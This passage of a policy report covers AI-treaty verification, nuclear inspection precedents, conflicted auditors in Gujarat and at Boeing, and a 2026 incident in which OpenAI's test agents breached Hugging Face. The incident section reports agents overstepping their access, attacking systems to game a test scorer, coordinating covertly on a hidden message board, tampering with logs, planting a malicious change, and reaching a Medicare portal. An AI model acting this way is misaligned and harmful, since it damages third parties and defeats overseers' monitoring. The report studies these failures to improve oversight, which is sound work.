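| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first break the ban, so the plan has almost no room for delay. It seems realistic for the largest sites, since intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Finding every cluster of 1,000 chips in ten days would be much harder, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily anyone could locate them.

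### Six layers of verification

Since every method misses something, Baker and colleagues propose combining six of them in a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They call these methods layers:

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors outside the chips measure power use and similar quantities.
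4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may reveal contradictions.
6. National intelligence agencies make their own enquiries.

Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. If three layers each missed a hypothetical 30% of violations, and their failures were independent, only 2.7% of violations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get past all three. In practice, the failures would overlap. A government that chooses only loyal staff for a secret project, for example, weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

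Governments could start using the last three layers fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. For now, the search for hidden sites would depend mostly on spies and people who disclose what they know, supplemented by satellite images and public information.

Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the treaty would also apply to clusters as small as 17 chips, which need far fewer people and leave far fewer traces. Layers that can catch a frontier project may therefore miss the smallest clusters the treaty covers.

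### Countermeasures against distributed training

Rahman concluded in May 2026 that distributed training weakens rules that rely on finding large clusters. His main recommendation is to track the chips themselves through a registry and location checks. He expects this to be highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments. Covering most chips would take years because many already in use cannot report their location.

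He also recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. He estimates that a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which the draft treaty already includes, would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Such a run would still be possible, but the developer would have to buy more equipment and employ more people, which would give investigators more to find.

Whistleblowers could be especially helpful here, since a project with many sites needs more staff than one with a single data centre. Rahman points to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. When he wrote, the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. The draft treaty offers no rewards because other countries might see them as payments for betrayal. This concern is reasonable between rival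 powers but matters less when a government pays its own citizens to report a company.

Challenge inspections would help too, because evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to all the suspected sites. He advises against limiting internet speeds, which would be an extreme burden on the public, and against monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to reveal very little.

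### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent for the proposed treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert their nuclear material to make them. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, cameras and seals, but it has a much weaker record with undeclared ones.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. From the early 1980s, Iraq also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same centre. The inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. The programme stayed hidden for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector described the enrichment work to American officials. In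 June inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away from a site, and in September they seized documents about the design of a weapon.

An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, though some intelligence agencies probably knew about it already. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had begun secret enrichment work in 1985, about 17 years before the plant was revealed. Under the rules that applied to it at the time, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so the secret construction was not clearly a violation.

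In both countries, routine visits to declared sites did not reveal the hidden work, and the decisive information came from people with inside knowledge. This supports the AI proposals' emphasis on whistleblowers and intelligence. The Natanz case also supports the treaty's rule that governments must register chips regardless of their use, because a duty to register that starts only when the forbidden activity does may come too late.

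After Iraq, the IAEA drew up stronger rules in 1997 that let its inspectors look for undeclared material and interview operators. The rules apply only to countries that accept them, and Iran had not done so when Natanz became public.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways, the most important of which is time. When the world learned about Natanz, Iran still needed years to produce enough material for a bomb, which left time for negotiations, sanctions and sabotage. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Finding it a year later might prevent the next run but would not undo the first. Unlike enriched uranium, a model can be copied, and the owner could already have copied its parameters to other places.

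AI training also leaves weaker physical evidence than uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves tiny uranium particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors can collect with a cloth and identify years later, while a chip used to train a forbidden model looks like any other chip.

AI chips are much more common in ordinary business than nuclear material is. A bank, a university or a film studio might own a cluster that could be used to break the treaty. Registering every group of more than 16 H100s would probably involve far more sites than the IAEA has to monitor.

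AI may be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect. Enriched uranium remains usable for a very long time, but chips usually become outdated within a few years, and replacements come from a small number of factories. A hidden project that lost access to new chips would gradually fall behind.

### Secrecy, state power and countries that stay out

One objection to the treaty is that inspectors could learn valuable secrets. To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Scher and colleagues propose supervising and logging this access, and forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices away. Military and intelligence facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, although other members might consider this unfair.

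These safeguards seem incomplete, because the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. A French or Japanese company would expose its work to the governments of its strongest competitors. The approved list would make training methods less secret anyway, but a company's data could still be valuable. Baker and colleagues hope that technology will eventually let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying data, but much of this technology does not exist yet.

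Another objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power. They would know where almost all the chips were, decide which medium-sized models people could train, and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this power, but reply that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is coming will see the treaty as trading a definite loss of freedom for protection from a speculative danger.

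Limiting the system to very large projects would reduce this cost. Baker and colleagues recommend such a limit and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The draft treaty shares power less widely. Its Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations.

The treaty would also have to deal with countries that refuse to join or later leave. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues propose denying outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, while letting members keep using theirs under supervision. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters. These measures might work well against a small country without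 a chip industry, but they would work poorly if China left, because it makes some of its own chips.

As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a country that was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that one failure could be fatal for everyone, so the threat of force has to be explicit. But an attack on a nuclear power could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence used to justify it might come from an informant with a grudge or a misread satellite image. The treaty requires credible evidence and a proportionate response, but any member could act on its own judgement, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. Requiring the Council's approval first would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but it would also let the United States or China veto an attack on its own secret project.

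## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Inspectors who find a training site still have to learn whether the model built there is dangerous, and they mostly depend on the developer for that. Two older industries show what can happen when a company pays or employs the people who judge it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In the United States, Boeing employees did some of the government's work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those airliners later crashed within five months of each other.

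### Why a developer may release too early

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to delay the release while its engineers fix a possible danger. Let *p* be the probability that releasing now causes a disaster that the delay would prevent. A developer that considers only its own losses will delay if:

*p* × (harm to the developer) > cost of delay

Society as a whole is better off with the delay if:

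*p* × (total harm) > cost of delay

In an example with invented numbers, *p* is 1%, the total harm is $100 billion, the developer's share of it is $10 billion, and delay costs $0.5 billion. The developer's expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion. This is less than the cost of delay, so the developer releases the model. But the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, twice the cost of delay. With the other figures unchanged, the developer's interests conflict with society's whenever *p* is between 0.5% and 5%.

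The developer's share is smaller because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and once it is bankrupt, the victims bear the rest. Compulsory insurance could increase the developer's share, as could the fear of losing customers after an accident. The example also leaves out what the public loses by waiting for a useful model, which can be a good reason to release early.

The developer usually supplies the estimate of *p* as well, and a moderately optimistic estimate can be enough to change the decision. If the developer reported 0.4% instead of 1%, the expected total harm would drop to $0.4 billion, and even a government that counted all the harm would see no reason to delay.

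A second opinion helps less than one might expect if both come from people who think alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two safety tests each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that the tests share. Then 10% of all faults lie in the blind spot, and both tests miss them. Each test also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, so the share that gets past both is:

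0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

That is nearly three times as many as with independent tests. Adding more tests with the same blind spot could never bring the figure below 10%.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment with pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a new audit system alongside the existing one for two years and compared the results (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

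The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, certain highly polluting plants had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator could withdraw the certificates of dishonest auditors, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

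The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At the usual price, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely looked at them.

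Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had staff from independent engineering colleges make unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the existing system and repeat the auditors' measurements. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

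Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, but the repeated readings did not cluster there. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, both sets of readings would have. Auditors even reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

### An experiment with independent auditors

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, entered the experiment, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

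- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- The engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

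Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some auditors still understated pollution. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

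Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

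The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed because almost all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report.

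The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no re-checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, leniency would attract customers even with re-checks. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just when the bonus began. But the bonus started for all of those plants at once, so something else might have caused the jump.

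Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the re-checks might have colluded with the auditors.

### Measuring pollution and measuring AI

The experiment shows that ordinary professionals can produce mostly honest or mostly dishonest reports depending on who hires, pays and checks them. There is no obvious reason why AI auditors should be different. But the remedy relied on accurate measurement. A pollutant has a legal limit in milligrams, and a second team with the same equipment can measure it again a few days later.

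Unlike pollution, dangerous abilities in AI models have no set limit and no standard instrument to measure them. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Two competent evaluators might get different results because one wrote better prompts, or because the developer updated the model between tests. If a regulator paid evaluators more when their results matched a re-check, it might mainly encourage them to use the same methods, making them more likely to miss the same problems.

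The method should work better for plain facts about a developer's conduct, because the findings depend little on who checks them. A second auditor could check how much computation a training run used, whether the company performed the tests it described, or whether a promised safeguard was switched on.

The small number of AI companies is another difficulty. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign to hundreds of plants, but only a few companies build frontier models, and an auditor would need considerable time to understand each one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. They add that auditors with few competitors may care more about their reputation, but the record of the few large American credit-rating agencies is a reason not to rely on that.

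Honest reports must also lead to penalties large enough to change behavior. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the plants most at risk of closure were the ones that reduced their pollution. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might prefer to pay if a delay would cost it $500 million.

### How Boeing employees came to work for the regulator

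In Gujarat the auditors at least worked for separate firms. In the United States, a manufacturer may not sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, has certified it, but the law allows the FAA to delegate some of the checks to the manufacturer's own staff. Under a programme that began in 2005, selected employees whom Boeing called authorized representatives decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the agency's requirements. Boeing continued to pay their salaries.

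The FAA intended to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and to stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones. This works only if someone sorts the designs correctly, and the manufacturer knows best which ones are new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how the sorting failed.

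The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one.

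On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

In June 2013, five years before the first crash, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have meant "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with this plan. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, so the FAA scrutinized it less than it otherwise would have.

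### Warnings that never reached the FAA

Boeing had evidence of the danger before the 737 MAX carried any passengers. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the result, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

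The representatives also noticed the two problems that later proved fatal. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not address these concerns properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

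In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the added power until after the Lion Air crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some of these omissions broke no rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to share the simulator result. A company can follow every reporting rule and still withhold the most important fact, which seems to be one of the most useful findings for anyone designing an oversight system.

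The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey that Boeing conducted among them in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a competing aircraft, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, testified that he told the 737's general manager in July 2018 that the military would stop production over such safety problems. He said the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

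The FAA had known for years that the Boeing employees who represented it might side with the company, and it had found some doing so. In December 2015 it settled this and other cases with Boeing, which agreed to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profits between 2010 and 2015, which exceeded $80 billion.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a later survey, 56% of the staff in the agency's certification service said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Government employees don't share directly in a manufacturer's profits, but they can still come to depend on its goodwill and its account of the facts.

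### Incentives or a blind spot?

Commercial pressure explains much, but probably not all, of what happened. The crashes were terrible for Boeing, whose best-selling aircraft was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. A company that understood the risk and thought only about money would presumably have connected MCAS to the second sensor. It seems more likely that many people at Boeing believed pilots would deal with any malfunction.

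On paper the aircraft had two layers of protection, but both relied on that belief, which weakened them. A second sensor seemed unnecessary if pilots could always correct MCAS, and there seemed to be no need to tell pilots about MCAS if it was only a small addition to a familiar system. The pilots were the backup for the software, but they had to diagnose its failure within seconds, amid a confusion of other warnings, without knowing from their manual that it existed.

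The committee's conclusions are open to dispute. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The airlines may also have made mistakes. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft stopped the nose-down movements by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

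Much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey results, so the findings about pressure and withheld information are fairly solid. But the FAA might not have prevented the crashes even if it had done all the work itself, since its engineers might have made the same assumption about pilots.

### What Congress changed

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the representatives more independent. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, a law passed in late 2020 gives the FAA direct approval of each employee who acts for it and requires it to appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with those employees throughout a certification. The law also requires manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.

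*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the law forbids anyone to put undue pressure on the representatives or give them work that conflicts with their certification duties. The law also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The U.S. Code now makes individual supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners liable to civil penalties if they interfere.

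The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a further policy from 2022 to protect the representatives from their employers. An expert panel required by the 2020 law later made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted all of them.

These reforms are weaker than Gujarat's in one important respect, because the manufacturer still pays the representatives. A ban on interference helps when a supervisor openly threatens an engineer, but it does less about the engineer's own wish to be a good colleague or get promoted. Direct contact with the FAA's advisers may be more valuable, since it gives the engineer an easy way to mention a doubt before it becomes a formal accusation.

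### The case for delegation

Congress had good reasons not to abolish delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that the FAA has limited staff and that manufacturers' employees know their products best. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reasons, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Flying became much safer during the last two decades of that period, so delegation is compatible with a good safety record. If the FAA did everything itself, it would probably have to hire many of its engineers from the manufacturers.

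The argument from expertise is even stronger for AI. Few governments could hire enough specialists to test every frontier model, and the models change faster than aircraft. Even critics of self-regulation would probably want the developer's experts to do most of the testing.

In aviation, a public authority delegates by setting the requirements and lending some of its power to people it can supervise. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA and written requirements to apply. Safety staff at an AI company generally have neither, because the company writes most of its own safety standards and doesn't need government approval for its model. AI developers' monitoring of their own systems is therefore not really delegation, and calling it that would make it sound better supervised than it is.

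AI oversight faces almost the same problem of sorting new systems from minor changes. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, and an AI developer can similarly describe a new model as an update of an old one. Kwon and Casper's example of a model that changes a little every day raises the same problem. An outside body would need to set the criteria for what counts as new and check some of the cases the developer has classed as minor.

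Experts inside a company also need a direct way to reach someone outside it. One of Boeing's own representatives asked about the single sensor almost three years before the Lion Air crash. If the rules had required Boeing to forward such questions to the FAA, the agency could have investigated without having to discover the problem on its own.

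## The Hugging Face break-in: what OpenAI saw and what outside investigators found

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works on a task by itself for a long time, for example by running programs and searching the web. As far as is publicly known, only OpenAI was monitoring the test. It discovered its agents' role a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

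The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn weaknesses in software into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. But agents running on a research model carried out most of the attack. Only a few OpenAI employees used that model, and the company never intended to release it. A law that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered the research model.

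### From the first alerts to the disclosure

OpenAI set out most of these dates in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
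| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
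| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model |

OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June its staff traced the suspicious activity to the right test, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and reported one to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered.

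Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more gently that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff on call in June have a partial excuse, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, and strange network activity looks less alarming there than elsewhere. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because OpenAI had learned two days earlier that agents had taken over one of its internal services.

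The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when its staff first noticed it.

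The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's monitoring started the search, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm who the attacker was. Those records were available because Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and was willing to disclose it publicly. A small business or a hospital might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had nobody to compare records with.

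### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR tests what AI models can do and studies the risk of people losing control of them. Redwood Research works on ways to keep AI systems safe even if they misbehave. Their joint report came out on the same day as OpenAI's. It was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune (2026).

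OpenAI's report mainly covers computer security, such as which systems the agents entered and how the company responded. The outside investigators focused on what the agents were trying to do. They could study this because the models write out their reasoning as they work, in what is called a chain of thought.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. OpenAI had already revealed the board's existence at a security conference on 5 August, and the investigation showed how large it was and what the agents used it for.

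The 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched for the test. The investigators did not study the rest, so their results do not show how an average agent behaves. However, the investigators' figures support OpenAI's claim that the research model was mainly responsible. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,196 records, and 1,074 of them (90%) came from that model.

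The investigators also changed the public account of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported, based on Hugging Face's own analysis, that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But the agents wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they could have passed only by using a trick.

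Agents also joined the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. This makes the incident harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. It does not contradict Carreira, since an agent can know that something is off limits without wanting to cause damage.

The difference affects how to prevent another incident. If the agents were only seeking answers, OpenAI could have solved much of the problem by keeping answers out of reach. If they would do forbidden things to satisfy a scorer, OpenAI also has to change what its training rewards and remove impossible tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment (the models did not act as their developer intended) as much as of security.

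### Who chose the investigators and what they could see

OpenAI chose the investigators, but they were not obviously friendly to it. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had publicly called for an investigation. He worked on this one with two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records and valued that use at about $400,000.

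On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published as a standard for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the impossible tasks suggest that the answer matters, but it could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the contents of the message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the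 research model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from accessing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The public has to trust them on this, but the agreement let them state whether important information was missing.

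The investigators also write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their judgements in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. METR doesn't need OpenAI's money the way Gujarat's auditors needed repeat business from factories, but it does need OpenAI to give it access again.

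People at OpenAI disagreed about how wide the investigation should be, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who worked with the investigators on OpenAI's behalf, worried that they would not get enough access.

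### What nobody outside OpenAI could check

The agreement excluded several of the questions that matter most for judging OpenAI as its own monitor. The investigators did not examine its safeguards, the full extent of the damage, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. The period they covered ended on 13 July, so it left out the whole week OpenAI took to realise what its agents had done.

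The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and the decision to let the June test continue. That account is fairly credible because much of it is embarrassing to the company, but OpenAI still decided what to include. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate its main findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers, so it was less independent than METR.

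Even within the agreed scope, the evidence had gaps. To estimate how much of the activity they could see, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. If the true share is 90%, the standard error for a sample of this size is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

The estimate could therefore easily be off by 6 percentage points in either direction. The coverage is good for describing the typical agent, but a rare and serious act could still be missing.

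Some records were also unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the records. These were all small experiments that were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign of successful tampering on a larger scale. They concede that skilful enough tampering would leave no sign, but they would then have expected to find some moderately skilful attempts too.

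The biggest weakness may be that the investigators could not read most of the material. Many records ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 records would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

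The investigators found that the analysis agent often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had tried to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident that they would have caught one.

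This is an unusually literal case of two safety checks sharing a blind spot. Using another developer's model would have reduced the overlap, but OpenAI would have had to share its confidential records with a competitor. Checking more of the analysis by hand would have required more people and time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access, but it also sees value in quicker, narrower ones.

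OpenAI still deserves credit for its response. It showed outsiders more than a thousand unredacted records while its own investigation was under way, and it published a list of warnings it had missed. It also stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it, which must have meant losing valuable research. The investigators describe its staff as forthcoming. Hardly any of this would have happened if the development had been secret, with no victim speaking up and no outsider knowing whom to ask. But OpenAI chose to take each of these steps, and another developer could lawfully have refused to let METR in.

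### A longer delay in the Medicare case

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It took longer to report another incident. In June 2026, its agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The access happened in June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later. By then OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 days. Even 10 days is longer than New York's new law would allow for reporting an incident, though the law might not have covered this case.

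Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the Medicare access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to review months of its agents' activity and notify the organisations affected. Searching old records takes time, and a company may want to confirm a suspicion before it alarms a government agency. But until the agency heard about the access, it could not begin to find out what OpenAI's agents had seen or close the gap they had used. Hugging Face had raised the alarm itself, whereas the government apparently depended on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare access.

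### The dismissal of three safety researchers

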